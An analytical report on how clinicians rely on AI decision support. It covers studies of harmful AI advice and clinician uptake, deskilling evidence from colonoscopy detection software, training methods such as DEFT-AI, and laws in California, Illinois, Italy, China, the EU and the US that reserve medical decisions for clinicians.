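*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the older, button-operated version. Reviewers judged the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and found that the clinician had fully or partly adopted it in 67 of them (58%). Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

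Part of this gap comes from how the reviewers counted, rather than from clinicians being drawn to bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The reviewers counted a clinician as following that advice if she left her plan unchanged, whereas she had to change her plan to follow good advice.

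A weakness of this design is that the AI reads the clinician's decision before judging it. Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-4o often repeats a doctor's mistakes when it sees them, and that newer models do so less. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model might therefore make the check more independent.

Korom and colleagues compared AI Consult's final colour in each category with the physicians' judgement of the same record, using visits from both groups:

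| Share of records with an error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative for everything except tests, where a green tick was no better a sign than a red alert. Even for treatment, the physicians judged that a third of the plans with a green tick contained an error, though disagreements among the physicians account for some of this.

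A clinician who stops thinking after seeing green could therefore miss a lot. Penda added the green tick because, without it, clinicians kept waiting in case a warning appeared. Njeri likens the feedback to having a superior who tells her "you're doing okay". Neither the first study nor the trial measured whether clinicians checked their own work less after seeing green.

### Learning from the alerts or leaning on them

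Some clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. Over the first study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at the history, which clinicians enter early in the visit, so better guidance on later steps can't be the whole explanation.

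This is also some evidence that clinicians did not come to rely on the check, a worry raised by the weak first answers in the French kidney trial. If they had started making careless entries and leaving the AI to catch the problems, more visits should have begun with a red alert.

However, the measure depends on GPT-4o's assessments. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, trigger a red alert, so clinicians could reduce their rate of red alerts by recording them every time, which is a good habit but doesn't show that they had become better at diagnosis. The study also lasted only 11 weeks, and neither it nor the trial took the tool away from clinicians who had grown used to it. Obong'o and colleagues didn't study dependence either, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance could erode clinicians' skills.

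### Whether acting first made the difference

The first study and the trial both compared having the tool with not having it. Neither tested an AI-first version, in which clinicians would see the AI's suggestions before writing anything, so neither proves that acting first helped. The improvement in the records could have come from the advice, the automatic checks or Penda's coaching, and might have been as large if clinicians had seen the AI's suggestions first. The randomized evidence on whether clinicians should act before or after seeing AI advice comes from vignettes such as those in Everett's trial.

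Clinicians who decide first don't necessarily stick to their decisions. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. At Penda, the button-operated version led to changes in 38% of the records reviewers examined.

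The software can record clinicians' decisions before the AI comments on them without adding a separate step, because clinicians have to fill in the record anyway. Responding to the comments can still take time. In the first study, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although in the trial it lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, so an extra three minutes per visit would mean seeing about one fewer patient an hour.

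## Unaided skill and the training of doctors

It isn't clear how well Penda's clinicians would now work without AI Consult. This matters for any decision a clinician has to keep, because if she can no longer make it without the software, she is only formally responsible for it. The most direct evidence on how using AI affects unaided skill comes from colonoscopy clinics in Poland, where doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

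### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if nobody removes them. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Clinics use it to measure quality because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Detection software marks anything on the live video that looks like a polyp.

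In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

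| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Fortune, 2025).

Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks, and searched less actively even when working without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. If the problem is a habit of attention rather than a lost skill, it could appear and disappear quickly.

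### What else changed in the Polish clinics

The detection rate with the software on does not fit this explanation well. If the doctors had only become less careful on days without AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before its introduction. In an earlier randomized trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. A similar increase would have raised the Polish doctors' rate from 28.4% before AI to about 34%, but their rate with AI was 25.3%.

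They may have searched less carefully every day, with the software making up only part of the difference. But the patients in the second period may simply have had fewer adenomas. In that case, the difference between 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it would be roughly the benefit to expect from the software, and the doctors may not have lost any skill.

The patients may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have been less worried about the people who had waited longer.

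The fall in the detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The share of men had gone up, which should have raised the rate. But the reason for referral was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so they could adjust only crudely for the kind of patient.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and they account for about two thirds of the shortfall. The rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average anyway.

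The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and eight cancers, up from six, so what they missed was probably less dangerous on the whole. Sánchez treats the study as an early signal, which seems about right.

### Taking the software away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

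| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but lost that gain when they worked without it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after AI as before it (1.03 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted average stayed above its starting level, but it was pushed up because three of the doctors with lower rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

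For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds after AI were 0.93 times those before (0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted figure in Poland was 0.69, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss that large, but a smaller loss would fit both studies.

Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile them: the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor who will have the software back tomorrow might search less carefully than one who knows it is gone. The Norwegian researchers also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so they could have missed a fall in detection that was limited to small polyps, as the Polish one may have been.

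A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish arrangement. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre who worked for three years both in rooms with the software and in rooms without it. Their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, notes that the study team included developers of the software.

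Researchers also disagreed over whether the detection rate in the Japanese data measures the right skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more cancers without the software (31, compared with 16 with it, in groups of equal size) and suggested that it distracts them with trivial polyps. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, so the two groups of patients had probably differed from the start.

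That reply is plausible, but Henry and East have a point about the measure. A doctor can raise her adenoma detection rate by finding more tiny adenomas while getting no better, or even worse, at finding lesions that can kill.

Based on the three studies together, a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced colonoscopists seems unlikely. The studies do not rule out a drop in vigilance while AI is in regular use, and none of them included anyone who learned colonoscopy with AI from the start.

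### Residents who never acquire the skill

Never-skilling is the failure to develop an essential competence (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*). For example, a resident might spend three years reading a software-generated list of five possible diagnoses before she examines each new patient. She would become quick at choosing among them but would hardly ever have to think of a diagnosis herself, so when the right one wasn't on the list, it wouldn't occur to her.

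Suppose the software also tends to leave out a torn aorta when the patient is under 40. The resident may come to believe that young people don't get torn aortas. This is mis-skilling, because she has learned the AI's error and will repeat it even with the software switched off. Deskilling could instead happen to her supervisor, who learned to make such lists years ago but no longer does.

Never-skilling is the hardest of the three to notice. A supervisor who is losing a skill can remember having had it, and the hospital may have records of his earlier performance. The resident has no earlier performance to compare with, and she looks competent as long as the software is running.

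Students can also pick up errors from AI-written teaching material. Sánchez describes an evaluation in which experts read GPT-4's summaries of the typical features of 184 diseases. They judged 56.0% good enough for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. Newer models would probably do better, but students are poorly placed to tell which summaries are bad.

Direct evidence of never-skilling in medicine is scarce. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used it scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions that required them to find errors in the code. This is a concern because doctors have to do something similar when they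 check an AI's advice, although one coding exercise is very different from a residency.

Other results are more encouraging. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) mentions a study in which radiology residents made fewer errors when they examined X-rays with AI. The Norwegian trainees show why such residents need to be tested without AI to find out whether they have learned anything. A retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), cited by Okumura's team, reported that trainees who had started out with detection software had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The trainees weren't randomly assigned, so it's hard to rule out that those who started with the software differed in other ways.

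Laurah Turner, an associate dean at the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine, told Cottingham that the Polish and radiology studies aren't really comparable and that nobody has yet done the research that would settle the matter. She thinks students lose skills when AI replaces their effort and may gain them when it demands effort. Her view fits the coding experiment and much of what psychologists know about learning, but her evidence on medical students is early and partly anecdotal.

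### DEFT-AI, step by step

Abdulnour and colleagues propose that supervisors address the problem by talking with trainees whenever they have used AI on a case. They call the method DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. According to the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), the method is meant for moments when a trainee can't fully retrace how the AI reached its judgement and would need a "leap of faith" to trust it.

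In an invented case, a 34-year-old woman has a cough, a slight fever and chest pain when she breathes in. The resident asked a chatbot, which listed pneumonia first, and now wants to start antibiotics.

The resident's supervisor begins with the diagnosis, asking what she thought was wrong before she opened the chatbot, what she typed and why. According to Ochsner's teaching slides, *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, this step is meant to separate the trainee's thinking from the machine's output. The resident says she suspected a chest infection and typed in the pain, the cough and the fever.

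He then asks what supports pneumonia, what counts against it, and how she has checked. According to Medical Brief, the supervisor should also ask how she thinks the AI reached its answer. The resident notices that the chest X-ray is clear. She also realises that she never told the chatbot that the patient has a swollen calf and takes the contraceptive pill, both of which make a blood clot in the lung more likely.

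For feedback, the supervisor asks what she would do differently. She says she would finish examining the patient before typing anything. He agrees, and adds that the clear X-ray should have bothered her more. In the teaching step, he draws a general rule from the case, that chest pain on breathing in with a clear X-ray should make her think of a clot.

Finally, he recommends how she should use AI next time. She may write her own list of diagnoses and then ask the chatbot what is missing, but for now she shouldn't let it write the first list for a patient with chest pain. At this step, a supervisor can say what a particular trainee may not delegate. He is telling this resident to work as what Abdulnour and colleagues call a "centaur", who divides the tasks between herself and the AI, rather than a "cyborg", who mixes the AI into every step.

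According to Ochsner's slides, a supervisor can start using the method tomorrow without new software. But the conversation went well because somebody knew about the calf and the pill. A supervisor who hadn't seen the patient could have gone through all five steps and still approved the antibiotics. Trainees are often better at using AI than their supervisors. Ethical Psychology suggests that the two explore the tools together, which is sensible as long as the supervisor still knows the medicine.

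If the resident read the chatbot's answer first, she may also be reconstructing what she thought beforehand. And the supervisor has to know that she used AI. According to Ochsner's slides, residents whose supervisors never discuss their own use of AI will use it badly and in private.

Abdulnour and colleagues drew on more than 70 earlier publications to design the method but didn't test it in a trial, so it isn't known whether residents taught this way catch more errors. The 20-hour course didn't fully protect doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice, which is a reason not to assume that this method will work.

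### What trainees should do without AI

In the survey of US health workers that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Mori told her there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". The proposals for training rest mostly on educators' judgement and differ on when students should start using AI.

Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore would give students access to AI in stages. Students would first show that they can reason independently. They would then use AI in exercises where they have to find and correct its errors, and only later decide for themselves when to rely on it. Liu's team argues that students who start too early may not learn clinical reasoning or when to check an AI's output, and may stop noticing their own uncertainty.

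Turner's college has AI-based exercises from the first year. When students at Cincinnati handed in reflective essays written by ChatGPT, Turner adapted an AI coach to take them through the reflection instead of writing it for them. Andy Qiao, a medical student in New York, practised psychiatric interviews with AI before he met patients, and found it made him less anxious. Neither tool supplies a diagnosis, so a medical school could introduce both in the first year and still follow Liu's stages for tools that do.

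For a tool that does propose diagnoses, the obvious rule is that trainees record their own reasoning first, because writing it is how they learn. The evidence on accuracy doesn't favour making qualified doctors do this for every case when the language model is strong. UCLA Health suggests that delaying AI cues may help doctors maintain their diagnostic skills by letting them engage more fully with the case. No trial described here has followed trainees long enough to see whether that happens.

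The rule is also easier to enforce with trainees. A resident would have little reason to type a quick guess and wait for the AI's answer if her supervisor read her first answers and counted them towards her assessment. The supervisor would also see which diagnoses she never thinks of, and could teach her those.

Residents need to pass a test before moving to each new stage, and the first test has to take place without AI. Otherwise the school tests the resident and the software together and can't tell whose work it is. The requirements for moving on should probably also differ by task, because a resident who can read a chest X-ray safely by herself may still be unable to work out why a patient is confused.

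For colonoscopy, the Israeli gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions with the software off, structured assessments of competence, and special teaching on hard-to-see lesions. Their letter replied to the Polish study and appeared in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology alongside another reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). While the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy was still working on its guidance, Levartovsky and Kopylov cautioned that there was little evidence to base it on. The society has since published a curriculum for using AI safely.

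Advocates of AI-free sessions tend to overlook the polyps that doctors may miss without the software. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients with the software and 31.9% before they had it, a difference of about eight in every 100 patients. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that clinics should give the software to trainees first, because trainees benefit most. Trainees also most need practice without AI, even though their patients gain most from the software.

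The conflict may be smaller for experienced doctors, who gained nothing from the software in Norway. But Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection was higher with AI whatever the doctor's skill, based on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals.

Supervisors could avoid this problem by running the software on a screen that only they can see. The trainee would have to search for polyps herself, and the supervisor could speak up if she passed one that the software had marked. The patient would lose little, and the clinic would get a record of what the trainee misses on her own. Trainees could also practise on recorded videos, where a missed polyp harms nobody. A trial could easily compare both arrangements with ordinary training.

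### Practice on planted errors

Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. Liu's second stage is meant to address this by having students look for planted or collected errors.

If the AI is wrong in every practice case, students will learn to reject whatever it proposes, including advice that would correct their mistakes. Teachers need to mix in plenty of cases where the AI is right, and to score both how often it misleads students and how often it corrects them. They should also include cases where the AI leaves out something important, so that students practise asking what is missing as well as looking for false statements.

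Scepticism can't replace knowledge. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. If the resident in the chest pain case didn't know that a swollen calf can point to a clot in the lung, doubting the chatbot would not have led her to the diagnosis. This is a good argument for Liu's order, in which students learn to reason through such cases before looking for an AI's mistakes in them.

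### Skills that may lapse

Van de Sande and colleagues object to treating every lost skill as a harm. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to other things, as they did with calculators. A colonoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for tiny polyps might put more effort into seeing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about the lesions she finds. On this view, the doctors in Poland could have become worse at unaided detection while improving at something else, though the study didn't measure whether they had improved at anything.

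Surgery went through something similar when keyhole operations replaced open ones for removing gallbladders. Most patients are better off, but surgeons get less practice at the open operation. They still need to be able to do it, because a keyhole operation sometimes runs into trouble and the surgeon has to open the abdomen, which leaves the difficult cases for the operation they practise less.

Van de Sande and colleagues similarly think that reallocating skills becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is absent, working badly or misleading. These situations require different abilities.

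Clinicians most need unaided skill for work that can't wait when the AI is unavailable. A clinic whose detection software fails can postpone a routine colonoscopy, or do it unaided and accept that it will miss more polyps. A resident whose patient is rapidly worsening at three in the morning has to decide without the chatbot, so she needs to be able to recognise and treat the common emergencies alone. Lenharo describes accountants who lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Hospitals would do better to use drills to find such gaps before an outage happens.

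If the AI is misleading, the doctor needs to be good at whatever the AI is bad at. Detection software can mark only what the camera shows. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current devices don't warn a doctor who has left part of the bowel wall unseen or is withdrawing the camera too fast, so she needs to keep those skills. They also worry about serrated polyps, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues agree that doctors' ability to find these might decline more, because finding them takes more mental effort. Their detection rate excluded one common kind, sessile serrated lesions, so their study can't show whether this happened.

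Finding tiny adenomas is a better candidate for a skill that can fade. The software is good at it, few tiny adenomas are dangerous, and a clinic can tolerate missing some when the software is down. A similar list of skills for doctors who use a language model is harder to write, because the model's errors are more varied.

If a hospital decides to preserve a skill, it has to measure that skill without the AI. The hypothetical doctor who is right in 75% of cases alone reaches about 84% with an AI that is right in 90%. If her own accuracy fell to 65% and she responded to advice as before, she would still reach about 79% with the AI. A hospital that looked only at her assisted results would see half of the loss, and the other half would affect her patients when the AI was unavailable. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and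 to schedule regular practice without it.

For colonoscopy, an audit of this kind works better for a clinic than for a single doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an auditor would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 800 from after it. Few doctors who normally work with AI will do that many without it. A clinic can pool its doctors' results, or test each doctor every year on the same set of recorded videos, in which the polyps have already been identified.

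## Laws that reserve decisions for clinicians

Some lawmakers have started to name decisions about patients that software may not make. California has done this for health insurers, Illinois for therapists, Italy for medicine as a whole and China for online care. The European Union and the US federal government mostly regulate the software instead, and try to ensure that its users can check its output. For over-reliance, the important difference between these laws is how much a clinician must do before the decision counts as hers.

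### California: refusals by health insurers

Before paying for an operation or a drug, a US health insurer often checks whether the patient needs it. The treating doctor sends a request, and the insurer approves, changes or refuses it. Senator Becker's office says insurers increasingly use AI to speed this up. California enacted Becker's bill on the subject, SB 1120, in September 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2025 (Open Minds, *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*).

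The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) prohibits AI tools from using medical grounds to "deny, delay, or modify" care. State law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse a request on those grounds. Under SB-1120, the clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

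*A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024) explains that insurers may still use AI in the review as long as it doesn't make the decision. The AI could summarise the record, compare the request with the insurer's criteria and draft the letter. It must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. The insurer must also review the tool's performance periodically and let the state inspect it.

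The statute is less clear about whether software may approve a request. The ban covers only denying, delaying and modifying requests, which suggests that software may approve them. But the next sentence of the statute reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval is arguably such a determination. That sentence refers back to the older rule, which covers only refusals and changes, so it probably doesn't stop software from approving requests. This reading is also sensible for patients, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, though it can expose a patient to unnecessary treatment.

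California's health plan regulator can fine a plan for each violation, although this part of the law sets no amount. A plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime. The law doesn't cover the treating doctor's own use of AI. If she follows a chatbot's advice not to request a scan, the insurer has no request to review.

### Illinois: therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, requires licensed professionals to conduct any therapy offered to the public. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients. Therapeutic communication includes reassuring someone in distress. These uses are unlawful even if a therapist approves the result afterwards.

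The rule for treatment plans is looser. AI may write one, subject to the professional's "review and approval", but the Act doesn't define either word. AI may also handle appointments and billing, keep therapy notes and look for trends in anonymised data. If the therapist wants to use AI on sessions that are recorded or transcribed, the client must first agree in writing.

After a hearing, the state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists but not physicians, so psychiatrists apparently don't have to follow its limits on AI.

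The outright bans should be easier to enforce than the rule on treatment plans. A transcript of a chatbot comforting a client is enough to show a violation, but a plan that a therapist approved without reading looks the same as one she read carefully and found no fault with.

### Italy: every medical decision

Article 7 of Law 132, the Italian Parliament's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), allows AI systems in healthcare to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but always leaves the decision to members of the medical profession. FNOMCeO (2025), the national federation of doctors' professional bodies, describes the rule to its members in nearly the same words. Patients also have a right to know when AI is in use.

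Article 7 sets no penalty and doesn't describe what deciding involves. Under another article, the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, so a software company could argue that Article 7 requires nothing new of its product. Reserving decisions for doctors would then matter mainly after something has gone wrong, when a doctor couldn't defend herself by claiming that the software made the decision.

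The same law sets up a national AI platform that will offer "non-binding suggestions" to doctors and other health professionals. Calling the suggestions non-binding settles who is legally in charge but doesn't make them less persuasive, since the AI advice that misled radiologists and pathologists in experiments was non-binding too. Nurses will also receive suggestions from the platform, but Article 7 leaves decisions to the medical profession, and it's unclear how that applies to decisions nurses normally make themselves.

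### China: online consultations and prescriptions

China restricts the use of AI to draft prescriptions as well as to decide on them, at least in online care. The National Health Commission's *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022), a notice on supervising online care, requires doctors to verify their identity before a consultation and forbids AI software from impersonating or replacing them. Doctors must issue every prescription themselves, and the notice forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. In Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), the law firm Zhong Lun still lists these rules as part of the framework for online care.

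AI may presumably still collect symptoms, summarise records or suggest a diagnosis, because the rules don't mention those uses. The rules set no penalties of their own and refer violations to existing laws on doctors and medical institutions. They require hospitals to make the whole process traceable, keep records of the online conversation, including any audio or video, for at least three years, and give provincial regulators access to data such as prescriptions. The commission encourages provinces to use AI to look for unreasonable care in those data.

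City News Service's 2026 news report *New Guidelines Take Aim at Online Prescription Drug Sales* shows the limits of such rules. An office worker in China whose chest felt tight answered a few questions from a chatbot in an app, and within minutes an asthma inhaler was on its way to her. Buyers of a weight-loss injection could get a digital prescription through a preset online consultation, although the drug normally calls for assessment by a specialist. The report doesn't establish whether a doctor properly considered either kind of purchase, and a doctor's name on the prescription wouldn't establish that either.

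China's drug regulator responded with guidelines that forbid platforms from using AI in place of licensed pharmacists to check prescriptions. This adds a second professional, who can catch a bad prescription if she has time to read it. If she approves prescriptions as fast as they arrive, two professionals may sign a prescription without either of them judging whether it is right.

### The EU AI Act: overseers who know about automation bias

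Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and emergency triage systems, but it doesn't reserve any medical decision for clinicians. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

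None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

When they do apply, a hospital might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a training course. There is little evidence that this would work, since the physicians in Qazi's study were still vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course. The requirement that overseers be able to disregard the output is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether the software lets users reject a recommendation and whether anyone does.

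Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require this for a diagnosis.

### The US exemption for advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, the FDA regulates some medical software as a device, so the maker may have to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention,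 diagnosis or treatment. Finally, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition rules out AI that reads mammograms or looks for polyps on live video, so the exemption is mostly relevant to software that works from text and numbers, including language models that comment on a patient's notes.

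The FDA explains how it applies the four conditions in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It published a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The guidance can't change the statute, but it shows companies which products the agency intends to regulate.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to stay outside device regulation. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined when that is the case.

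Radiologists in Spitzer's study were far more likely to make the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 when they saw a ranked list than when they saw a single answer. This is one study of difficult imaging cases, but it suggests that making doctors choose from several options, as the old requirement did, wasn't much of a safeguard, and that relaxing the requirement may do little harm.

The FDA also relaxed its approach to risk scores. According to Cooley, the new guidance gives examples of scores the agency doesn't intend to regulate, including one that estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. This is more concerning because doctors can easily anchor on a single number, as Rosbach's pathologists did with the AI's estimates. They can review the basis for a score only if the software shows what went into it and how much each part counted.

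The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions. In 2022, it treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third condition, because such software did more than support a clinician's decision. It now deals with urgency mainly under the fourth condition. The National Law Review reports that the agency will consider both time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can review the advice independently. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed in practice, and it still hasn't made clear which decisions count as time-critical. Cooley mentions advice that needs a response within 24 hours as an example of what the agency would regulate.

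This concern fits better under the fourth condition, since it depends on whether a doctor has time to check the advice. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its worry about automation bias only with an aerospace paper from 2004. That criticism of the citation is fair, but newer medical experiments, such as Rosbach's with the countdown, would have supported the worry better.

A harder problem is that the fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* describes it this way, in wording close to the statute's. A company can meet the condition by clearly showing the software's sources and reasoning, whether or not doctors read them. Doctors who do read them are still at risk of over-reliance, as Chanda's study of cited passages showed. A product like the one in that study might well qualify for the exemption.

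### A reviewer who signs in ten seconds

An invented case shows how far these laws reach. A physician works for a California health insurer whose AI reads each treatment request, approves the clear ones, and drafts refusal letters with medical reasons for the rest. She signs 300 refusals in 50 minutes, or one every ten seconds.

The insurer has very probably broken SB 1120. Her signature on every letter lets it argue that a licensed physician, not the AI, refused the care, but the law also requires her to review and consider the request and the patient's history and circumstances. Nobody can do that in ten seconds for a patient with a complicated illness. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) likewise interprets the law as requiring an individualised determination for each patient.

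The other laws don't clearly cover an insurer's refusals. Even the EU Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, doesn't mention refusing claims. The table therefore puts the same ten-second approval in a setting where each law would apply.

| Law | What the clinician approves | Is ten seconds enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California | A refusal to pay for care | No, unless the case is trivial |
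| Illinois | An AI-written treatment plan | Enough for approval, doubtful for review |
| Italy | An AI's choice of treatment | Probably, since a doctor formally decided |
| China | An AI-written online prescription | Irrelevant if the draft itself breaks the ban |
| EU, once in force | Advice from a high-risk system | Probably, if she is trained and free to reject it |
| US exemption | Advice from exempt software | Yes, since the condition applies to the software |

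The entry for China depends on whether the ban on automatically generated prescriptions covers a draft that a doctor then confirms. If it does, an inspector could prove a breach from the software alone, without knowing what the doctor was thinking, but the ban would also stop a careful doctor from using a good draft.

### Proving that nobody read the file

To prove the Californian case, the regulator would need to know how fast the physician worked. SB 1120 doesn't explicitly require insurers to record how long a reviewer spent on a request or which documents she opened. But it requires every written refusal sent to a doctor to carry the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the regulator can count how many refusals went out under one name in a day. The regulator can also inspect the AI tool, whose logs may show how long reviews took.

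The total number of refusals and the time spent on them can be better evidence than any single case. If reading a request and the relevant history takes at least two minutes, the physician could have read no more than 25 files in 50 minutes. At least 275 of her 300 refusals therefore broke the rule, even if nobody can tell which ones. A patient who received one of the 300 refusals could argue that there was a more than 90% chance that nobody had considered her case.

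The insurer would dispute the two minutes. It might claim that the AI had summarised each file, that the refusals were simple, or that the physician had read the files the day before. The summary is its best defence, because the law requires the physician to consider the patient's history but does not explicitly require her to read the original record. But if the AI left out a failed earlier treatment, the summary would support the refusal and she would not see the reason to overturn it. A regulator could check a sample of summaries against the records.

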